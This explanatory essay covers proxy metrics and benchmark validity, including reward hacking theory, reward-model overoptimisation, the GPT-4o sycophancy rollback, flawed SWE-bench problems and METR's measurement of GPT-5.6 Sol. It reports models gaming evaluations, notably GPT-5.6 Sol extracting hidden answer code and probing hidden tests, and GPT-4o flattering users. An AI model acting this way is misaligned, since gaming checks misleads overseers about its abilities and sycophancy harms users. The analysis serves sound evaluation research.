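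For example, suppose one reply in 1,000 is useless but has odd formatting that makes an automatic scorer rate it above every normal reply. A chatbot that writes 10 replies and sends the highest-scoring one will send one of these useless replies about 1% of the time. This rises to nearly 10% if it writes 100 replies, 63% if it writes 1,000, and almost 100% if it writes 10,000. The scorer is equally accurate on an ordinary sample of replies in all four cases, but a chatbot that chooses from more replies is more likely to find one that the scorer overrates.

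### When is a proxy unhackable?

Skalse and colleagues turned the guarantee into a definition for *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring reward. A *reward function* gives points for each action in each situation, and a policy's value is the total it can expect to earn, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be a policy's value according to the proxy and J₂ its value according to the target. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

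J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the target. If no such policies exist, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

A *trivial* reward function, which gives every policy the same value, always meets this condition, but nobody can learn anything from it. Two *equivalent* functions, which rank all policies in the same order, also meet it, but a developer who has an equivalent function doesn't need a simpler stand-in. A useful proxy would leave out some details of the target and still be unhackable.

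Unhackable proxies can exist. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

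A small change in what the owner wants can also make a proxy hackable. If two of the rooms are worth 1 and 1.5 points and the kitchen is worth 2, counting the clean rooms is an unhackable proxy. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because a clean kitchen is now worth more than the other two rooms together.

The proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable for a robot with fixed habits, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans each of the three rooms with a probability of 50%. The owner, who values all the rooms equally, can expect 1.5 points, and the proxy gives 1 point. Training then raises the probabilities for the attic and the bedroom to 60% and lowers the kitchen's to 10%. The proxy rises to 1.2, but the owner's value falls to 1.3.

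Both rewards in this example are linear, meaning that each is a weighted sum of the three probabilities. We can picture each reward as an arrow that points in the direction in which it rises fastest. The proxy's arrow is (1, 1, 0) and the owner's is (1, 1, 1). If we scale both arrows to length 1 and take a step equal to the proxy's arrow minus the owner's, the two scaled rewards change by

1 − cos θ for the proxy and cos θ − 1 for the owner,

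where θ is the angle between the arrows. Unless the arrows point the same way, cos θ is less than 1, so this step raises the proxy and lowers the owner's value. If the robot can adjust each probability slightly up or down, it can always take a small step in this direction.

The same reasoning applies in more complicated environments. A policy's value is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take that action there. Value is therefore linear in these frequencies, which Skalse and colleagues call *visit counts*. They showed that small changes to a policy can shift its visit counts in every direction the environment allows. So over all *stochastic* policies, which may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if at least one is trivial or the two are equivalent.

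Excluding bad policies doesn't help. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy score, or only policies that almost always take the same action in the same situation. Both sets leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

Restricting the policies to a finite list does help. Skalse and colleagues proved that every target then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any proxy that distinguishes between them must rank them either as the target does or in reverse.

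A developer choosing among a few finished versions has a finite list, unlike a training procedure that can adjust a policy freely. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists for that list, not that accuracy, or any other metric the developer happens to have, is one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises Skalse and colleagues' definition as too restrictive, because it puts a reasonable approximation in the same class as a reward unrelated to the target. Skalse and colleagues largely accept this. The definition counts any pair of policies, including ones that training is very unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't learn to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give a low score to a policy that did. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unrestricted search over policies, but it doesn't predict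 how often a proxy will fail.

### Spending what the proxy leaves out

To predict failure, we need to know something about what the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a system whose proxy covers only some of the things a person values. Its main example is a content recommendation feed. The feed's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. To represent limited user attention and screen space, the model requires the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100.

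Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, no quantity can fall below zero, and optimisation proceeds like this:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
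| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage. The total value also rises at first, because the feed started with more diversity and well-being than the designer needed and very little revenue. After the halfway point, each further gain in revenue and engagement is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to get it, and the feed ends up worse than it began.

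Once the system has used up the limited resource, it can raise the proxy only by reducing the things the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation settles at a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. They also give conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level, whatever the optimisation method.

These conditions are demanding. Everything the person values must compete for the same limited resource, and the things the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Pushing the world too far in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each extra unit of something brings less benefit or requires giving up more of everything else. The system must also continue until it has raised the proxy as far as possible. The model doesn't apply to a spam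 filter that gets better at recognising fraud without blocking more legitimate mail, because that improvement doesn't use up anything its customers value.

Economists have long studied a similar problem in employment, where employers can reward only what they can observe. An employee whose bonus depends only on the number of calls answered has a reason to spend less time on each caller. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites 1991 work on this problem by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

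Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. One is to make the system hold everything outside the proxy constant. Any gain on a correctly weighted proxy is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. But the designer would have to protect many things without having listed them.

The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. This doesn't work with every system, because a system that destroyed a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue could do unacceptable damage before anyone intervened. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces a quantity omitted from the proxy only as far as the proxy requires. The designer can then guarantee a gain, as long as the system makes only small changes, by including in the proxy whatever brings the most value for the resources it uses.

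In the table, revenue and engagement quality were the right choice at the start because raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the limited resource, while raising diversity from 7 to 8 would use 15. Once all four quantities reach 5, raising any of them uses the same amount, and the designer should stop the system or change the proxy. The designer can do this only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. If the designer combines both remedies, holding the omitted quantities constant at each step and choosing what to trade next, the system can reach the best possible state.

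### How far can developers optimise a reward model?

A chatbot's reward model, which predicts the replies people prefer, is also a proxy. Measuring when its scores become misleading would take a very large number of human judgments. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* model. This model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these comparisons to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

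They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* replies and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

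*R* is the gain in the gold score, and *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the replies from the original model's. *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The values of α and β depend on the proxy model's size and training data.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can calculate the gain for any number of replies. Using the proxy to choose the best of 10 replies gives a gain of 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 replies and falls to 0.75 with about 22,000, but a developer watching only the proxy score would not see that the gain had peaked.

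Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* formula from data for up to 1,000 replies, and its predictions held up well when tested on up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. The researchers attributed the fall in gold scores mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the replies become less like those the proxy learned from as optimisation proceeds.

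Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help, for the same reason that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer should update the feed's proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* ln *k* to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, which they did not test.

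Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of data. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies to each. The highest gold score a proxy could reach rose roughly in line with √(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. A formula based on ln *M* did almost as well for that proxy but significantly worse for the larger ones.

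This growth is slow, since a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(ln *M*) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that developers should let the chatbot diverge further from the original only as the logarithm of the data grows. Too little divergence misses possible gains, and too much risks over-optimising. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise to about a third of the preference labels, changing them.

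Both studies used a gold model rather than people. Gao and colleagues point out that people can also prefer replies that only appear to be what they wanted. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Experiments with a gold model can't reveal that kind of error, because they treat the model's judgments as correct by definition. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a language model against their proxies. This approximates reinforcement learning but can't show what a model would learn over a long training run.

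According to Aouad and colleagues' review of other work, the same rise and fall occurs when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models, or using a cautious estimate of the reward, can reduce the problem.

### When health costs stood in for health needs

A proxy can also fail without heavy optimisation if it was a poor measure for some people from the start. This happened in the healthcare case that Fazelpour used to argue that a loss of accuracy may only reflect a bad proxy. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm of a type that affected millions of American patients. Health systems used its risk scores to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help. The programmes offering this help had limited places, as *Risk scores, label bias,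 and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, so the scores were supposed to find the patients who would benefit most.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same risk score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

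The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems used that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 worth of care a year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, receives $7,000. A version of the algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient as needing more care.

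The usual checks could miss this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the costs were predicted equally well for Black and white patients. The algorithm may have been quite good for an insurer budgeting for costs, but for a patient who needed help it was worse than its accuracy suggested. Training it on more cost records wouldn't have solved the problem, and the remedy was to predict something closer to illness itself.

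The 46.5% figure is a calculation of what would happen without the disparity, not a measured change in who received help. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. But the same problem arises whenever people with the same need get different amounts of a service, because records of its use will underestimate the needs of those who get less.

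### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew shows what can happen when several proxies are wrong in the same direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company wanted to make the model more intuitive and helpful. Instead, the model became *sycophantic*. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

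OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

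OpenAI then reviewed the new version in several ways before releasing it. Each of its signals stood for a different standard:

| Signal | What it measured | Standard it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training | Whether a user liked a reply when they read it | The user's immediate satisfaction |
| Offline tests | Performance on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | General usefulness |
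| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, but also replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Protection from serious harm |
| A/B test | Clicks on the thumbs buttons, choices between replies and usage patterns in a small group of users | What users prefer during a short trial |
| Expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's published rules for its behaviour | OpenAI's view of good conduct |

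OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new training signal. If people tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, training on those clicks makes it more agreeable, and a test based on them then counts that agreeableness as an improvement. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their unease was more informative than another favourable result based on clicks would have been.

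OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to hold back a model if its behaviour worries testers, even when the A/B results are good.

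The update may have been an improvement by the standard of what users liked in a short trial, but it was worse by the standard of what was good for them over time, which none of the numerical signals measured. OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment of its own mistake. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

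### Proxies often work well

Someone might object that these arguments would count against almost any attempt to build a useful system, because nobody can train on the target directly. Even a careful survey records what people say about a system, which isn't quite the same as what they want from it. Developers therefore have to choose between proxies, and their choices have produced chatbots that people find helpful and filters that catch spam.

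Optimising an imperfect proxy can still improve a system. Gao and colleagues' gold score rose before it fell, so moderate optimisation against an imperfect reward model made the replies better. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers who took some care had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues that deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings. Optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five settings but not in the other four. Even after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

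But a proxy's past success is weaker evidence than it looks. In the experiments with reward models and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed, the target rises with the proxy at first, which is when developers learn to trust the proxy. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which both rose together until the target suddenly collapsed. More capable systems could find high-scoring behaviour that weaker ones missed. Gao and colleagues said their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

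So the objection justifies using proxies, but not assuming that a proxy that has worked so far will keep working as a system is optimized further against it. Developers can limit how far training moves a system from a version they trust, and update the proxy as the system changes. They can also keep one measure out of training and use it only to check the result. A mail provider might train its filter on labelled messages, then phone 200 customers to ask whether they have missed any important mail. The survey is a proxy too, but its errors probably differ from those in the labels, so a filter that exploits errors in the labels is less likely to do well in the survey.

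This protection weakens as the provider uses the survey to choose between filters. If the provider surveys customers about 500 candidate filters and releases the one with the best result, some of that filter's lead will probably come from errors in the survey, and the provider will need another measure to find out how much.

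## What a higher benchmark score shows

A benchmark score is evidence about a model, much as an exam mark is evidence about a student. A developer who announces a higher score usually wants people to conclude that the new model is better at some task, such as fixing software, and therefore more useful to them. Both conclusions may be right, but each depends on assumptions that the score doesn't establish.

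Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence tests. Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, so psychologists treat it as a *construct*, a quality they infer from people's answers. A test's *construct validity* is how well it measures the quality its users say it measures.

### The assumptions between a score and a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only in combination with further assumptions, so anyone who draws the conclusion should list the assumptions and look for evidence on each. Four of their steps lead from a score to a choice of model:

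| Step | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on new questions of the same kind | The model is independent of the test questions, which are a large enough random sample |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other benchmarks for the task | Results hold up with other data, related problems and other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It is this good at the task itself | The questions capture the essentials of the task and cover its range, and the metric reflects success |
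| Decision | People should use it for a certain purpose | The choice reflects what they stand to gain and lose, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

Generalisation, extrapolation and conceptualisation together support the claim that a model is better at a task. The decision to use it needs separate support, because the better model can still be the wrong one to use. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, an image they borrow from the test theorist Michael Kane. The failure of one step can be enough to leave the conclusion unsupported.

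More modest claims need fewer steps. "Version 2 fixes more bugs like the ones in this benchmark" needs only generalisation, while "version 2 is better at programming" also needs extrapolation and conceptualisation. A benchmark of small bugs might leave out the design of large programs, an omission psychologists would call *construct underrepresentation*. If a model can also raise its score by remembering published answers, the benchmark has *construct irrelevance*, meaning that something other than programming skill affects the result.

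### Why rankings hold up better than scores

In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, who studied multi-task benchmarks with Zhang, accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and that their results often don't transfer to the real world. But he thinks benchmarks have clearly driven progress, and that they have done so because they rank models well.

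His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When Recht and colleagues later collected new photographs by the same procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was again the same.

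Suppose two models score 80% and 75% on the old photographs and 68% and 62% on new ones. Someone who used the old scores to choose between them would still pick the better model, although it would be right less often than the expected 80%. A benchmark can be easier than real work and still rank models correctly, as long as it is easier for all of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often those models will be right.

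Rankings don't show the size of an improvement, which can depend on the metric. About 20% of ImageNet's photographs have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark counts only one as correct. When experts supplied every suitable label, the differences between models shrank. The benchmark's usual metric also allows five guesses, so a model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks despite four absurd guesses.

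Even the ranking of models can be unreliable when their scores are close. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, and all the models did poorly. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

Hardt himself says the stability of the ImageNet era doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models, where adding a weak model can reorder the leaders. Language models also train on much of the internet, so some may have seen more test-like material than others. He compares a model that has seen more to a weaker student who beats a stronger one by preparing harder for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it, to measure how well each one does after equal preparation.

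### Does an exam measure the same thing in a model as in a person?

Developers often report how their models do on exams written for people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor might display a number but wouldn't be measuring a pulse.

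They use a standard model of a test question:

*X* = α + λξ + ε.

*X* is the score on the question, ξ is the trait the test is supposed to measure, λ is how strongly the score depends on that trait, α is a constant, and ε is noise. A test has *measurement invariance* if test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. If λ is 0.8 for people but 0.1 for language models, we can learn a lot about the trait from people's scores on the question but very little from models' scores.

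Suppose a medical student and a model are equally good at treating patients, but the model has trained on thousands of published exam questions. The model will probably get a higher mark on the exam. So a mark that would show a student is ready for the ward doesn't show that the model is.

This argument weakens comparisons between models and people more than comparisons among models. Two models with similar training may well have similar values of λ, and researchers can check whether a score predicts anything else without assuming that the model has a human trait. For instance, Epoch AI's index predicted METR's time horizons fairly well. But Sühr and colleagues point out that measurement invariance can also fail between models, so researchers need to test for it there too.

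### Broken problems in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 with the help of software engineers. For each problem, the model gets a description of the bug and the code from before programmers fixed it. The model then writes its own fix, and automatic tests that it can't see check whether the fix works and whether the rest of the program still does.

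In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the problems. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

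The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% figure is a share of only the problems that models often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all the other problems were sound, a model that fixed every bug correctly but never guessed an unstated requirement would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

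OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. All the models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model's reasoning included a requirement that was in the program's release notes but not in the problem. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score.

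Such flaws can also change a ranking. Suppose model A solves 350 of the 418 sound problems and 5 of the 82 flawed ones, while model B solves 335 sound problems and, because it has memorised more of the published fixes, 30 flawed ones. B scores 73% and A scores 71%, although A is better at fixing bugs. If no model had been trained on the answers, the flawed problems would probably lower all the models' scores by similar amounts, and Hardt's defence of rankings would apply.

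OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classified 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, while human engineers classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside auditor who checked the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

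The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. Models can pass some of these because the tests are too lax, which was the flaw human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks. Models can also pass by copying solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

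But these flaws can't account for the whole rise. Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would explain only 30 of the 57 points. At least 27 points must come from sound tasks. Some of those solutions may have been copied too, but the audit gives no reason to think that all of them were. The models very probably got better at fixing software, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

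### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR measured the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating. The 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks, in skilled human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

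METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers with code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
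|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows why scoring matters so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at four-hour tasks and succeeds honestly in 13, or 65%. In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in seven, fails honestly in nine and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate on the long tasks is 35%. The rate falls by 30 points over two doublings of task length, so it should reach 50% after one doubling, at eight hours.

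If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the model has seven successes in 16 attempts, or 44%, and the same calculation gives a time horizon of about 10.6 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 55%. The model then succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks, so the tester has to guess where the rate would fall to 50% by extending the same trend. This gives 32 hours, four times the first result, although only four of the 40 attempts involved cheating.

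METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The uncertainty is greatest for long tasks, because only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR could reduce this uncertainty with more long tasks and better ways of detecting cheating. It could also test whether the model can solve the same tasks without cheating, since a model that cheats may not have needed to.

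Whether an answer obtained by breaking the rules should count as a success is a choice of standard, which better measurement wouldn't settle. A company that wants working software should count it as a failure, because code that extracts the expected answer doesn't fix anything. Someone worried about models breaking into computer systems might treat the same behaviour as evidence of skill, though not at the task METR set. Discarding these attempts instead of scoring them would make the model look more capable than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, because discarding them would remove failures from its score.

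The choice also affects the ranking. An earlier METR test gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol is below that figure and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. It would be well ahead of Mythos Preview if 270 hours were right. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

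### Is better good enough?

Even if a model really is better at a task, it may not be more useful to a particular person. In 2020, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky compared leaderboards with practitioners by treating both as consumers of models, each with its own *utility*, or benefit. A leaderboard's utility depends only on accuracy and rises only when a model moves up the ranking. A practitioner also cares about qualities such as size, speed and energy use, and can benefit from a gain in accuracy too small to change the ranking.

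Suppose a new model takes first place on a leaderboard by getting one more question right in every 100 than the previous leader, but costs ten times as much to run. A small firm that pays for each answer may be worse off if it switches. The firm may gain a good deal if another developer improves a cheap model from 70% to 75%, even though the top score stays at 80%.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes whether a model is better than an alternative from whether it is good enough to use. Its review of 200 conference papers on language and computer vision suggests that researchers concentrate on the first question. The papers relied heavily on metrics such as accuracy, which don't distinguish between kinds of error. They rarely reported results for separate groups and never analysed fairness.

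Interviews with people who use benchmarks show the same division. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy for *More than Marketing?* (2024). All found benchmarks useful for comparing models. For researchers, beating the previous result was often enough to count as success, and one said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark.

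People in product development and policy also had to ask whether a better model was good enough. One said he had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Another got "very nervous" when colleagues proposed to do so, because nobody can know in advance how people will use a model. Low scores had more influence than high ones, since a bad result could stop a project while a good one usually led to further testing. The sample was small, mostly male and entirely based in the United States, so it can't show how common these views are.

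A model can get better at a task and still not be good enough to do it unsupervised. If a new model cuts the rate of dangerous errors in drug doses from 8% to 4%, it is clearly better at the task. But a hospital that can tolerate an error rate of at most 0.1% still needs a pharmacist to check every dose. The pharmacist's workload might hardly change, and most of the benefit would be lost.

Some benchmarks come close to measuring what users need. One interviewee worked on speech recognition, where the usual metric is the share of words that a system gets wrong. He found such benchmarks helpful, which makes sense because most people who want a transcript want the right words in it. By contrast, an interviewee who evaluated medical models found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't predict performance in clinical settings well.

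### Users who wanted the false positives

*Beyond Accuracy*, a case study by Northeastern University's Data Culture Group, describes developers who found that their users didn't want what the metric rewarded. They had built a system for Pregnancy Justice, an American legal advocacy organisation that tracks criminal cases against people in connection with pregnancy. Each week, the system searched online news and sent the organisation articles that might describe such cases.

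Nearly 40% of the articles it sent were irrelevant. The developers called this the false positive rate, though in the terms used for COMPAS it means the system's precision was about 60%. They found the result alarming and tried three ways to improve it.

They first retrained their simple word-counting model on articles that the organisation's staff had labelled, which cut its false positive rate in testing from 55% to about 10%. They then tried more complex language models. The best had a false positive rate of 7%, against 12% for the retrained model in the same comparison, but took at least 31 times as long to run and produced more carbon emissions. The organisation and the developers agreed that the gain didn't justify the extra running time and emissions.

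The third option was to send only articles the model was more confident about. This would reduce the number of irrelevant articles but also miss some relevant ones. When the developers explained the trade-off, the staff said they wanted the false positives, because articles about related policies and other kinds of criminal cases helped them understand the wider situation.

A version that sent fewer such articles was better by the developers' original standard but could be worse for the users, even if it missed nothing relevant. The staff presumably wouldn't want an unlimited number of irrelevant articles, and the same system might annoy a lawyer with ten minutes to look for new cases. This is a single case reported by the developers themselves, but it shows that an accurate metric can still count something useful as an error. The developers learned this by talking to the people who read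 the results, and testing on more articles wouldn't have revealed it.

### Measuring what people can do

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that benchmarks answer *first-order* questions about a system's immediate output, such as how often its answers are accurate. Whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work is a *second-order* question, and answering it requires studying people who use the assistant.

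Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose a definition of utility that puts those people at the centre. Utility is the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal because they used the system:

*U* = *C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>.

*C* is a list of measures of what the person can do, such as the quality of their decisions and how much they remember. It depends on the person, the goal, the setting and the time. Mondal and Bhardwaj prefer to keep these measures separate, because combining them can hide a loss on one behind a gain on another.

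The comparison point also matters. Suppose a junior programmer fixes 10 bugs a week. After six months with an AI assistant, she fixes 16 a week with its help but only 8 without it. The assistant now lets her fix 8 more bugs a week than she could alone, but her own ability has fallen by 2 bugs a week since she started using it. An employer who expects to always have the assistant may be satisfied, while the programmer may worry about her next job.

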